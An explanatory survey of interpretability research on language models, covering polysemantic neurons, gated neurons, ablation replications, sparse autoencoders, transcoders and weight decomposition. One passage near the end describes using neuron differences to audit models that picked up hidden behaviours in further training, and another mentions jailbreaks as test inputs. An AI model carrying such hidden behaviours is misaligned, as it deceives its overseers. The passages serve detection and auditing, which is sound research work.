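ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives researchers some reason to expect individual neurons to be interpretable. Two studies from 2023 led many of them to look for meaning in units other than single neurons.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, examined a small language model that had one layer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages that web browsers send to websites. A rater scored neurons for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, given when the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

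*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the work of explaining neurons. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron in GPT-2 and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text, and the explanation was scored on how well the predictions matched the real values. OpenAI reported that a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, later wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the share was about 1.7% by the study's most generous measure.

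*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the top 0.6% of neurons, which GPT-4 had rated as well explained, and found even these explanations far from faithful.

Other measures had already given much higher figures. In blinded experiments published in 2022 in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, people quickly found a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in ordinary language models. The 35% and the 1.7% don't contradict each other, because finding a hypothesis is easier than predicting activations. But anyone who quotes a percentage of readable neurons has to explain how they were counted.

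### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in Google's image network InceptionV1, responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah also found a circuit, a group of connected neurons, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network was storing the car feature across neurons with spare capacity, and later neurons could recover it from the combination.

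Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argued in his October 2026 essay that he and the rest of the field had misread these examples. He writes that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons, so the network was not storing a car feature there. He knows of no other published circuit of the right kind. One bad example removes evidence that many researchers had relied on, but it doesn't prove that superposition is absent elsewhere.

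Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and to the weak tools of the time. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. In the new version, he finds 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

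Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest ones covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. If networks packed unrelated things together when they ran out of neurons, the smallest versions should have had the most confusing neurons. This is the most direct test in the essay, but it concerns image networks, and Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

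Cammarata attributes much of what still looks polysemantic to a pattern he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by responding to one thing and extends to related things during training. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This would seem reasonable to someone who had watched the neuron develop, but a programmer who halted the finished model and read a high activation would not know which of the three had caused it.

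### Neurons with a gate

Most recent language models use gated neurons, which are more complicated than the ones in the 2023 studies. A gated neuron reads its input x twice, with two sets of weights, and multiplies the results:

g = w_gate · x, u = w_up · x, a = SiLU(g) × u

The dot stands for the usual weighted sum. SiLU(g) is g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ), a smooth function similar to ReLU that is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. The neuron then adds a × w_down to the residual stream, where w_down is a fixed list of weights.

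| g | u | SiLU(g) | Activation a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

A ReLU neuron is either off or positive, but this one can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers call the two signs its poles. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) explain in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that strong activations at the two poles come from inputs in nearly perpendicular directions, so it makes sense to count each pole as a separate unit. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) go further and examine all four combinations in the table, because the combinations have quite different functions in some neurons.

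The choice of which pole to call positive is arbitrary, because flipping the sign of every weight in both w_up and w_down doesn't change what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller, related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

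Cammarata's estimate depends on how he treats weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. He counts the weak responses as part of the same function, but a stricter judge might count three functions. Some of the neuron's seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which his tool had missed because it analyzed only the preceding text. He warns that the percentages are rough and depend on the threshold and on what counts as one thing.

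The model, the tools and the definition of success all changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, so the rise doesn't measure how much clearer neurons have become.

### Three tests on a mixture-of-experts model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published by Goodfire in November 2026, provided more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of the model, a router sends each token to a few experts, which are small MLP blocks, and one shared expert also processes every token.

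They began with an ablation that kept each token's 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2% of the expert activations, yet the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The 320 neurons differ from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that the model could do without the others altogether.

To find out what the strong activations were for, Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier parts of the network had caused each one and which later parts used it. They grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron was mainly about Colorado but had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

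Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways.

| Use of the description | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a passage activates the neuron | 95% correct | random text |
| Predict strong activations token by token, to replace the real ones | repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron | the most damage that such a replacement could repair |
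| Write a text that activates the neuron | stronger activation than in any existing text | a collection of 10 billion tokens |

The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because random text is an easy comparison. A judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can easily reject a random recipe. A passage about Utah would be a harder test of whether the description is precise.

The 73% is a share of the loss reduction that the best possible replacement would achieve. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and the best possible replacement would lower it by 0.008, then a score of 73% means that the predicted replacement lowers it by about 0.006. The test is still the most demanding of the three, because the prediction has to be good enough for the rest of the network to use.

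If a text written from a neuron's description activates the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text, this shows that the description names something the neuron responds to. But a description of the Colorado neuron could pass this test even if no one had noticed that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

All five researchers, including Cammarata, work for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's founder, Eric Ho, told an investor that people will need to understand, edit and debug AI models, and that Goodfire makes this possible. So the company gains if customers believe models are readable. On the other hand, Goodfire's *Understanding and steering Llama 3* describes earlier tools based on sparse autoencoders, which the new results suggest may be less necessary than people thought.

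### Reading a neuron by what it adds

Some researchers connected with Anthropic have also returned to neurons, though colleagues there disagree. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson) still described neurons as polysemantic and dependent on context. Three months later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap) answered three common objections to reading neurons. Shone and Dunlap did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

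One objection to reading individual neurons is that a neuron responds to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap reply that researchers should also look at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have little in common, but the neuron makes the token "John" more likely in both cases. An existing automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

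To find out how typical this is, they examined a sample of activations with a method that lists the words a direction in the stream makes more likely. In about 1% of cases or fewer, the neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. The useful finding is that a neuron's list of output weights, w_down, seldom mixes unrelated concepts. Its output is expected to be consistent, because a neuron always adds some multiple of the same w_down.

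Another objection is that the same direction may mean different things in different layers, so a label from layer 10 would not help in layer 20. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

The remaining objection is that models spread each fact over many neurons. The experiments partly support this, since the researchers usually had to switch off many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A developer could therefore follow how the model recalls a fact but would have no single neuron to repair.

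The "John" neuron also shows why people can disagree about the same evidence. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, from a 2026 conference, lists five criteria researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning, including whether it responds to a coherent set of inputs and whether it plays a single causal role. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron has a consistent effect even though its inputs are incoherent, somewhat like a variable that stores which name to print but not the person it refers to.

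### Weak activations and rare phrases

Shabalin and Piotrowski, who are also connected with Anthropic, compared neurons with transcoders. A transcoder is a second network that imitates an MLP block using more units, only a few of which are active at once. In late layers, more than half of all transcoder activations came from units that nearly copied a single neuron, although many researchers had expected transcoder units to be easier to read than neurons.

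In an automated test of how distinct each unit's texts are, neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, did about as well as transcoder units when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it used the full range. The toy networks that computed absolute values had the same weakness. The result also fits Tigges and colleagues' finding that strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, account for most of a neuron's influence. The two groups disagree more about how much weak activations matter than about the facts.

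Neurons also lack some features that transcoders have. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, researchers picked the transcoder unit and the neuron that best separated text with the phrase from text without it, then checked what activated each most strongly. The transcoder unit responded to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron did so in almost none. In a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was about 20%.

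In another example, Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red" using three polysemantic neurons in layer 22. None of these neurons was specific to red, but the transcoder had units that combined two to four neurons and were specific to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are not sure whether the model itself uses such combinations as units.

Other comparisons favour the alternatives more clearly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found the units of sparse autoencoders much more interpretable than neurons, even when only the strongest neuron activations were kept. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, neurons gave worse explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The AlexNet result does little to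 weaken Cammarata's estimate, because he argues that later architectures are easier to read. The autoencoder result is harder to reconcile with it, unless the automated descriptions of 2024 were too poor to capture what neurons respond to.

Some earlier comparisons also did not test neurons fairly. They used the numbers that an MLP block adds to the residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary, instead of the activations of the neurons inside the block, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

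### How many neurons a model needs for one token

Goodfire's ablation result comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group writing as inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They capped the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep to stay within that limit.

Larger models had to keep a smaller share of their neurons on each token. The share was 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it had to keep about twenty times as many. The same pattern held in all four families of dense models, meaning models without experts.

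| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The replication also makes the original figure look less striking. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert's neurons too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, up from 7.8%. If the test ranks all the active neurons together and removes the weakest wherever they are, the model needs 12% of them. That is still a small minority, so the main result holds.

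Experts have another advantage that may have little to do with their neurons. In two mixture-of-experts models, an expert neuron's strongest activations fell on only a few different tokens. The replicators then ignored the router and sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent clarity in those models therefore came from the sorting, because a neuron that receives only a narrow range of tokens has little opportunity to respond to unrelated ones. The replicators have not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

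The replication's title overstates its evidence. The study counts neurons but does not try to label them, and a neuron can have a clear meaning even if 286,000 others are needed at the same time. No labelling study has yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

### The residual stream and the neurons

Superposition could occur in a transformer without making its neurons unreadable. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a well-trained transformer that is short of space to compress features in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons.

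Part of her argument is that the stream must hold much more in much less room. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 112 neurons across its layers for every number in its stream.

If features overlapped in the neurons as well as in the stream, every layer would add errors like the one in the French recipe example and pass them on. A network could use some of its capacity to correct them, but Linsefors thinks this probably wouldn't be worthwhile. She also points to a method that splits a model's weights into components, which yielded fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there were neurons.

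One of the toy networks from 2022 is evidence for the other side, because it computed absolute values for more features than it had neurons. It had only one layer of neurons, though, so its errors could not build up from layer to layer. Nobody has settled how much such a buildup matters in a large model.

Even if Linsefors is right, neurons might still have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off. The input is always one of four equally common types, A, B, C or D, and the network has to predict which. If the neuron is on only for A, the network gets A right and has to guess among the other three:

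loss = ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron is on for both A and B, its state always leaves two possible types, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore favor the neuron with two meanings. This is not superposition, because a single on-off neuron has no room for overlapping directions. Whether A and B would be related, as Cammarata expects, or arbitrary depends on what other benefits grouping them would bring.

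### Which texts the researchers used

The quality of a neuron's label depends on the texts used to produce it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but asks which prompts and documents it used. People want to look inside models largely to explain unexpected behaviour, and ordinary text may include few examples of it. testingthewaters suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), strange tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

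An average loss can also hide serious damage to rare cases. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, and removing its weak activations raises the loss by 10 on one token in every thousand. The average rises by 0.01, or 0.5%, well below the 2.9% limit in both studies. The model could still fail badly on the prompts a developer was trying to debug.

The objection leaves open whether the labels fail on unusual text, which researchers could test fairly easily with the same tools. Until they do, a neuron's label is best read as a description of its strong activations on ordinary text.

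### Debugging with labelled neurons

If Cammarata's estimate is right and a developer has a reliable label for most poles, the assumption that each value has a known meaning would hold for a large part of the network. The developer could search the labels for "Colorado", as a programmer searches for `brush_width`, and set a conditional breakpoint that halts when the matching pole is strongly active. The number of activations would also matter less, since a computer can filter 286,000 of them by label.

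Reading individual neurons would help most when the developer knows which steps a correct answer requires. If a model gives Phoenix as the capital of the state that contains Boulder, the developer knows the intermediate step should be Colorado, and can check whether the neurons for Colorado or those for Arizona were active midway through the computation. In a similar task, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that encoded the intermediate state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons.

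Flattery is a harder case. A developer might find a neuron labelled "praise for the user's work" and read an activation of 5.7. They would know what the number means but not whether it is too high, because strong praise is appropriate only if the user's essay is good. Someone has to judge the essay first, and that person could then judge the reply without looking at any neurons.

The labels would leave gaps as well. If 3% of Llama-3.1-8B's 917,504 poles could not be explained, as in Qwen3-32B, about 27,500 poles would remain unexplained. Labels for MLP neurons also don't describe individual numbers in the residual stream or in attention.

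Early practical results are moderately encouraging. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their contribution was more distinctive in audits of models that had picked up hidden behaviours in further training. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in such a model with the same neuron in the original, using the original weights as reference values, and the differences helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

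## Splitting activations and weights into readable parts

Neuron labels do not explain the residual stream. To read the stream's features, a researcher needs to know their directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates these directions from a large sample of activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train after the language model is finished. Its encoder turns one token's activations, x, into a much longer list, z, in which almost every number is zero. Its decoder then rebuilds x from that list. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the two steps as:

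z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and the matching row of W_dec is that feature's direction. The function σ sets most strengths to zero, so the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a fixed offset. In the SAEs that Google published for its Gemma 2 models, σ sets any value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

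Training lowers this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, ‖z‖₀ is the number of features in use, and λ is the penalty per feature, which the researcher sets. If λ were zero, an SAE with more features than coordinates could learn to copy its input without splitting it into readable parts.

The earlier example with three features in two dimensions shows how the terms conflict. French text had the direction (1, 0) and cooking had (−0.5, 0.87). Suppose a French text produces the activation (1.9, 0.3). An SAE could describe this activation in two ways.

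| Description | Squared error | Loss if λ = 0.2 | Loss if λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × French | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 2.07 × French + 0.35 × cooking | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Training favours the description with one feature when λ is higher and the one with two when λ is lower. The researcher's choice of λ therefore partly determines whether the SAE's description of this text includes cooking.

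### Labelling features and testing the labels

Training produces features that have numbers but no names. As with neurons, researchers usually have a language model write the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used the topic tags, such as "baseball", that people add to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and counted the feature as predicting a tag when that share passed a threshold.

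They scored each match with a version of F1, a measure that is high only if the feature picks out most of the posts with the tag and few others. If a feature picks out 50 posts, including 40 of the 80 about baseball, its precision is 40/50, its recall is 40/80, and its F1 is 0.62. High precision with low recall may mean the feature represents something narrower than the tag, such as one league.

Another test doesn't need a label. A judge, usually another language model, is given several texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to identify the one that doesn't. With five texts in total, random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

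Neither test establishes that the model uses the feature, so researchers also change its strength and watch the output. If they simply replaced x with an edited reconstruction, they would also lose everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct. They therefore calculate the error x − x̂ first and add it back after the edit. The result is the same as adding a multiple of one direction:

new x = x + (new strength − old strength) × direction

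Raising the French feature from 1.9 to 5 in the one-feature description changes the activations from (1.9, 0.3) to (5, 0.3), leaving the unexplained 0.3 unchanged. In 2024, Anthropic used this kind of edit to make a version of Claude bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers, whatever the question.

### From one layer to whole conversations

The SAE that Bricken and colleagues presented in 2023 split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In 2024, OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on a single layer of GPT-4, and Google released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Training the Gemma Scope SAEs took more than a fifth of the computation used to train OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, and Google had to save about 20 million gigabytes of activations.

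An SAE describes what a model has stored at one point but not how the next block uses it. Partly for this reason, many researchers moved on to transcoders, which imitate a whole MLP block. In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP blocks, which makes it easier to trace a computation through the network.

Both tools still produce a lot to read. If 50 features are active on each token, a 400-token reply has 20,000 feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a way to shorten the list. Kevin Der and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream averaged over a whole turn, meaning everything the user or the assistant writes before the other responds. In this example, a developer would have 50 features to read for the entire reply.

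Researchers compared the turn-averaged SAE with an ordinary SAE on the middle layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one conversation, the user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the model answered 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature concerned incorrect answers in number puzzles, which is much closer to what someone debugging the reply would want to know.

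A language model then judged both sets of features. Given the features of one turn, it identified that turn among ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones. Ordinary features often correspond to specific words in the text. But when judging which set described a turn more completely, the model preferred the turn-averaged features 77% of the time. Averaging discards the position of each activation, so a developer who wants to find the token where a reply went wrong still needs ordinary features. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary.

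### What the reconstruction leaves out

A natural way to test an SAE is to replace the real activations with its reconstruction and run the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, wrote that the best SAEs then available did very badly on this test. With one SAE inserted in one layer, a model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

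The damage can look small on the scale that many papers use. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, and setting one layer's activations to zero raises it to 10. If an SAE's reconstruction gives a loss of 2.4, a researcher can report that it recovers 95% of the difference. Yet a model may need many times more training to reach a loss of 2.0 than to reach 2.4. In a reply, Leo Gao agreed that such percentages are misleadingly large, but wanted researchers to also judge SAEs on how well people can explain their features. Neel Nanda replied that it is hard to convert a loss into an amount of training, and thought SAEs might be useful despite their errors.

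*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that GPT-4 did no better than it had after 10% of its training when the 16 million features of its SAE replaced one layer's activations. Steering avoids this loss by adding the SAE's reconstruction error back, but nobody has labelled what that error contains. If a developer is investigating a rare behaviour, the SAE may well have left it out.

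Errors can also build up when several replacements work together. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks of a small language model with transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output. One set, trained with correct inputs to every layer, raised the model's loss by as little as 0.18 when it again received correct inputs. When each transcoder instead received the imperfect results of the earlier ones, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5, which is more than the original model's loss of 2.71. Transcoders trained with imperfect inputs failed on correct ones. They had evidently learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of copying what each MLP block does. Most transcoders are trained to copy one block's output at a time, which makes them less prone to this problem.

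The features also depend on how many units researchers give an SAE or transcoder. With more units, a broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues matched the units of a small transcoder with those of one about eight times larger, and 57% of the small one's units had more than one counterpart. The narrower features may still be useful, but an SAE with 16 million features is not evidence that GPT-4 has 16 million features.

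### Simple baselines

In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a model work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

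An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Text about baseball therefore scores zero if the feature was pushed so hard that the text is gibberish. SAEs did worse than several simple methods, and prompting the model to mention the concept worked best.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench tested SAEs with poor labels and a poorly chosen steering strength. AxBench used one strength for every feature, whereas they tried 20 and chose the best for each. With these strengths and their own labels, SAEs in Gemma 2 did almost as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of weight changes for each concept, but still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers had trained the model to follow instructions.

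Their reply is convincing about the features they tested. But they first removed features that seemed unlikely to steer well, then kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. A developer usually starts with a particular concept and needs a feature for it, and these results don't show how often a good one exists.

Steering is also only part of the case for SAEs. A prompt can make a model write about baseball, but it can't reveal what the model represented while it was writing something else. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results that did more to weaken the case for SAEs, because they concerned detection. A simple probe trained directly on the model's activations recognised prompts with harmful intent better than classifiers built from SAE features did.

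A probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, so the result matters less to a developer who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model. The result still contributed to a change of direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that they had moved from reverse engineering whole networks to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to split models into interpretable components, similarly now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Its researchers still use SAEs to investigate conversations in which a model behaved badly.

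### Splitting the weights

An SAE's features describe the results of a computation, while parameter decomposition splits the weight matrices that produced those results. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a version for language models called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each piece is a matrix built from two lists of numbers, v and u. Given an activation x, the piece calculates the weighted sum v · x and adds that multiple of u to the output. So v determines how strongly the piece responds to x, and u determines the direction of what it adds. Such a matrix is rank-one because all its outputs lie along that single direction. A matrix's rank is the smallest number of these pieces that can add up to it, but VPD may use more pieces than that, just as a network may store more features than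 it has dimensions.

The three directions from the earlier example illustrate this. Let one piece read and write along the French direction, another along the cooking direction, and a third along the direction for computer code, (−0.5, −0.87). Added together, they make a matrix that multiplies both coordinates by 1.5. Its rank is two, but it has three pieces. For a French text with the activation (1, 0), they write:

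| Piece | What it reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Cooking | −0.5 | (0.25, −0.43) |
| Code | −0.5 | (0.25, 0.43) |
| Sum | | (1.5, 0) |

If a normalisation step follows, only the direction of the output matters. A researcher could remove the cooking and code pieces together, because (1, 0) and (1.5, 0) point the same way. Removing only the cooking piece would leave (1.25, 0.43), which points in a different direction. VPD counts a piece as unneeded only if the model's output is preserved under every combination of removals, including partial ones, so all three pieces are needed here. In a real matrix with hundreds of dimensions, most unneeded pieces read values close to zero, which makes them easier to remove.

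Without the stricter rule, a method could create a separate piece for every text in its training data, switch on one at a time, and reproduce the model's output perfectly. The pieces would form a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. The stricter rule prevents this by requiring that leftover pieces can be switched on at any time without doing harm.

### How VPD learns the pieces

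A second network, trained along with the pieces, reads the model's activations and predicts the importance g of each piece on each token, from 0 to 1. VPD then multiplies the piece by a mask m:

m = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is, and the piece stays. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so VPD may remove the piece, keep part of it or keep all of it. The training objective has five terms.

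| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | changes in the model's output when r is random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | changes in the output when an optimiser picks the most damaging r it can find |
| Importance | needing many pieces on a token |
| Frequency | pieces that are needed very often |
| Remainder | any difference between the original matrix and the sum of its pieces |

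The frequency term adds a larger penalty for one piece needed half the time than it adds in total for two pieces each needed a quarter of the time, which discourages merging two unrelated jobs into one piece.

The adversarial term is the main addition to the previous method. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced random masks because the method before it needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings. Random masks worked in toy networks, but in a language model an optimiser could find a combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal made the output worse than random guessing.

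### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to their own four-layer language model, which has 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, into at most 38,912 pieces in total. An MLP matrix could have 3,072 or more pieces, even though its rank is at most 768. Only about 10,000 pieces ended up in use across the model, and processing a token required 205 of them on average.

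The table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces in place. The last column gives the share of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Pieces in place | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |
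| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

These figures are poor compared with the original's, but they are for a whole model, whereas the 10% for GPT-4 came from replacing a single layer. The comparison is rough because the two models differ greatly in size and training.

VPD also does not fully meet its own standard. The researchers used an optimiser to search for damaging removals among the unneeded pieces, then measured how far the model's probabilities moved from the original ones, with zero meaning no change. The result was 0.83 after 20 optimiser steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8. The researchers don't think a decomposition should withstand unlimited attack, because an optimiser can add up many tiny effects that never matter in practice, but they concede that they don't know how much resistance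 is enough.

VPD had mixed results against transcoders. It degraded the model less for the same number of active pieces when each method was trained in its usual way. This advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the final output, but VPD's increase in loss stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 whichever kind of input the layers received. In the intruder test, VPD's pieces scored about as well as the units of ordinary transcoders once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

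VPD hardly splits its pieces further when it is allowed more of them. With limits from half to four times the usual number, about 6,500 to 7,000 pieces were regularly active. Yet two runs with different random starting numbers do not produce the same pieces. The researchers matched each direction from one run with the closest from another and averaged the similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The average was about 0.5 for VPD and 0.81 for ordinary transcoders. So a stable count is weak evidence that VPD has found the model's real parts, and a developer could not reuse labels from one run in the next.

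### Attention and a hand-made edit

VPD's clearest advantage is in splitting attention layers, which was difficult with earlier methods. An attention layer has several heads, each with its own weighting of earlier tokens. Researchers had often treated a head as the smallest unit. One head in this model's second layer attends mostly to the previous token, but VPD found one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix that together produce this behaviour across several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing almost any other query piece had little effect.

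The researchers also edited the model by hand. They chose a piece that is needed on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and seldom elsewhere. They kept the list it reads with and changed the list it writes with to the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o", and the edit affected ordinary colons much less. The edit required no training, and the researchers could predict its effect.

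Conventional training still did better when it had enough data. A LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near emoticons and in other text. A LoRA trained on only ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit near emoticons but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues call this case cherry-picked, because they looked for a behaviour that depends on few pieces. Manual editing may be most useful where good training examples are scarce.

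### The cost of decomposing a model

The network that predicts importances has eight layers and roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. VPD trained for 400,000 steps on about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of the amount used to train the model. Each step also requires several passes through the model, because the optimiser has to search for damaging masks. The settings, particularly the learning rates and the penalty on importance, need adjusting for every new model.

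In their forum post on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready" for larger models. Llama-3.1-8B has about 120 times as many parameters as the model they decomposed. They expect trouble with any layer that runs many circuits on every token of every text, because VPD separates circuits by finding tokens for which they aren't needed.

### What each method names

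Goodfire distinguishes reading a model's activations from understanding the computations that produced them. The distinction is close to the one between a variable and a line of code in an ordinary program.

| Method | What it splits | What a label describes | What the emoticon example might yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | activations at one point | something present on this input | "an emoticon is starting", strength 5 |
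| Transcoder | an imitation of an MLP block | a step in the imitation | "if an emoticon is starting, make a bracket likely" |
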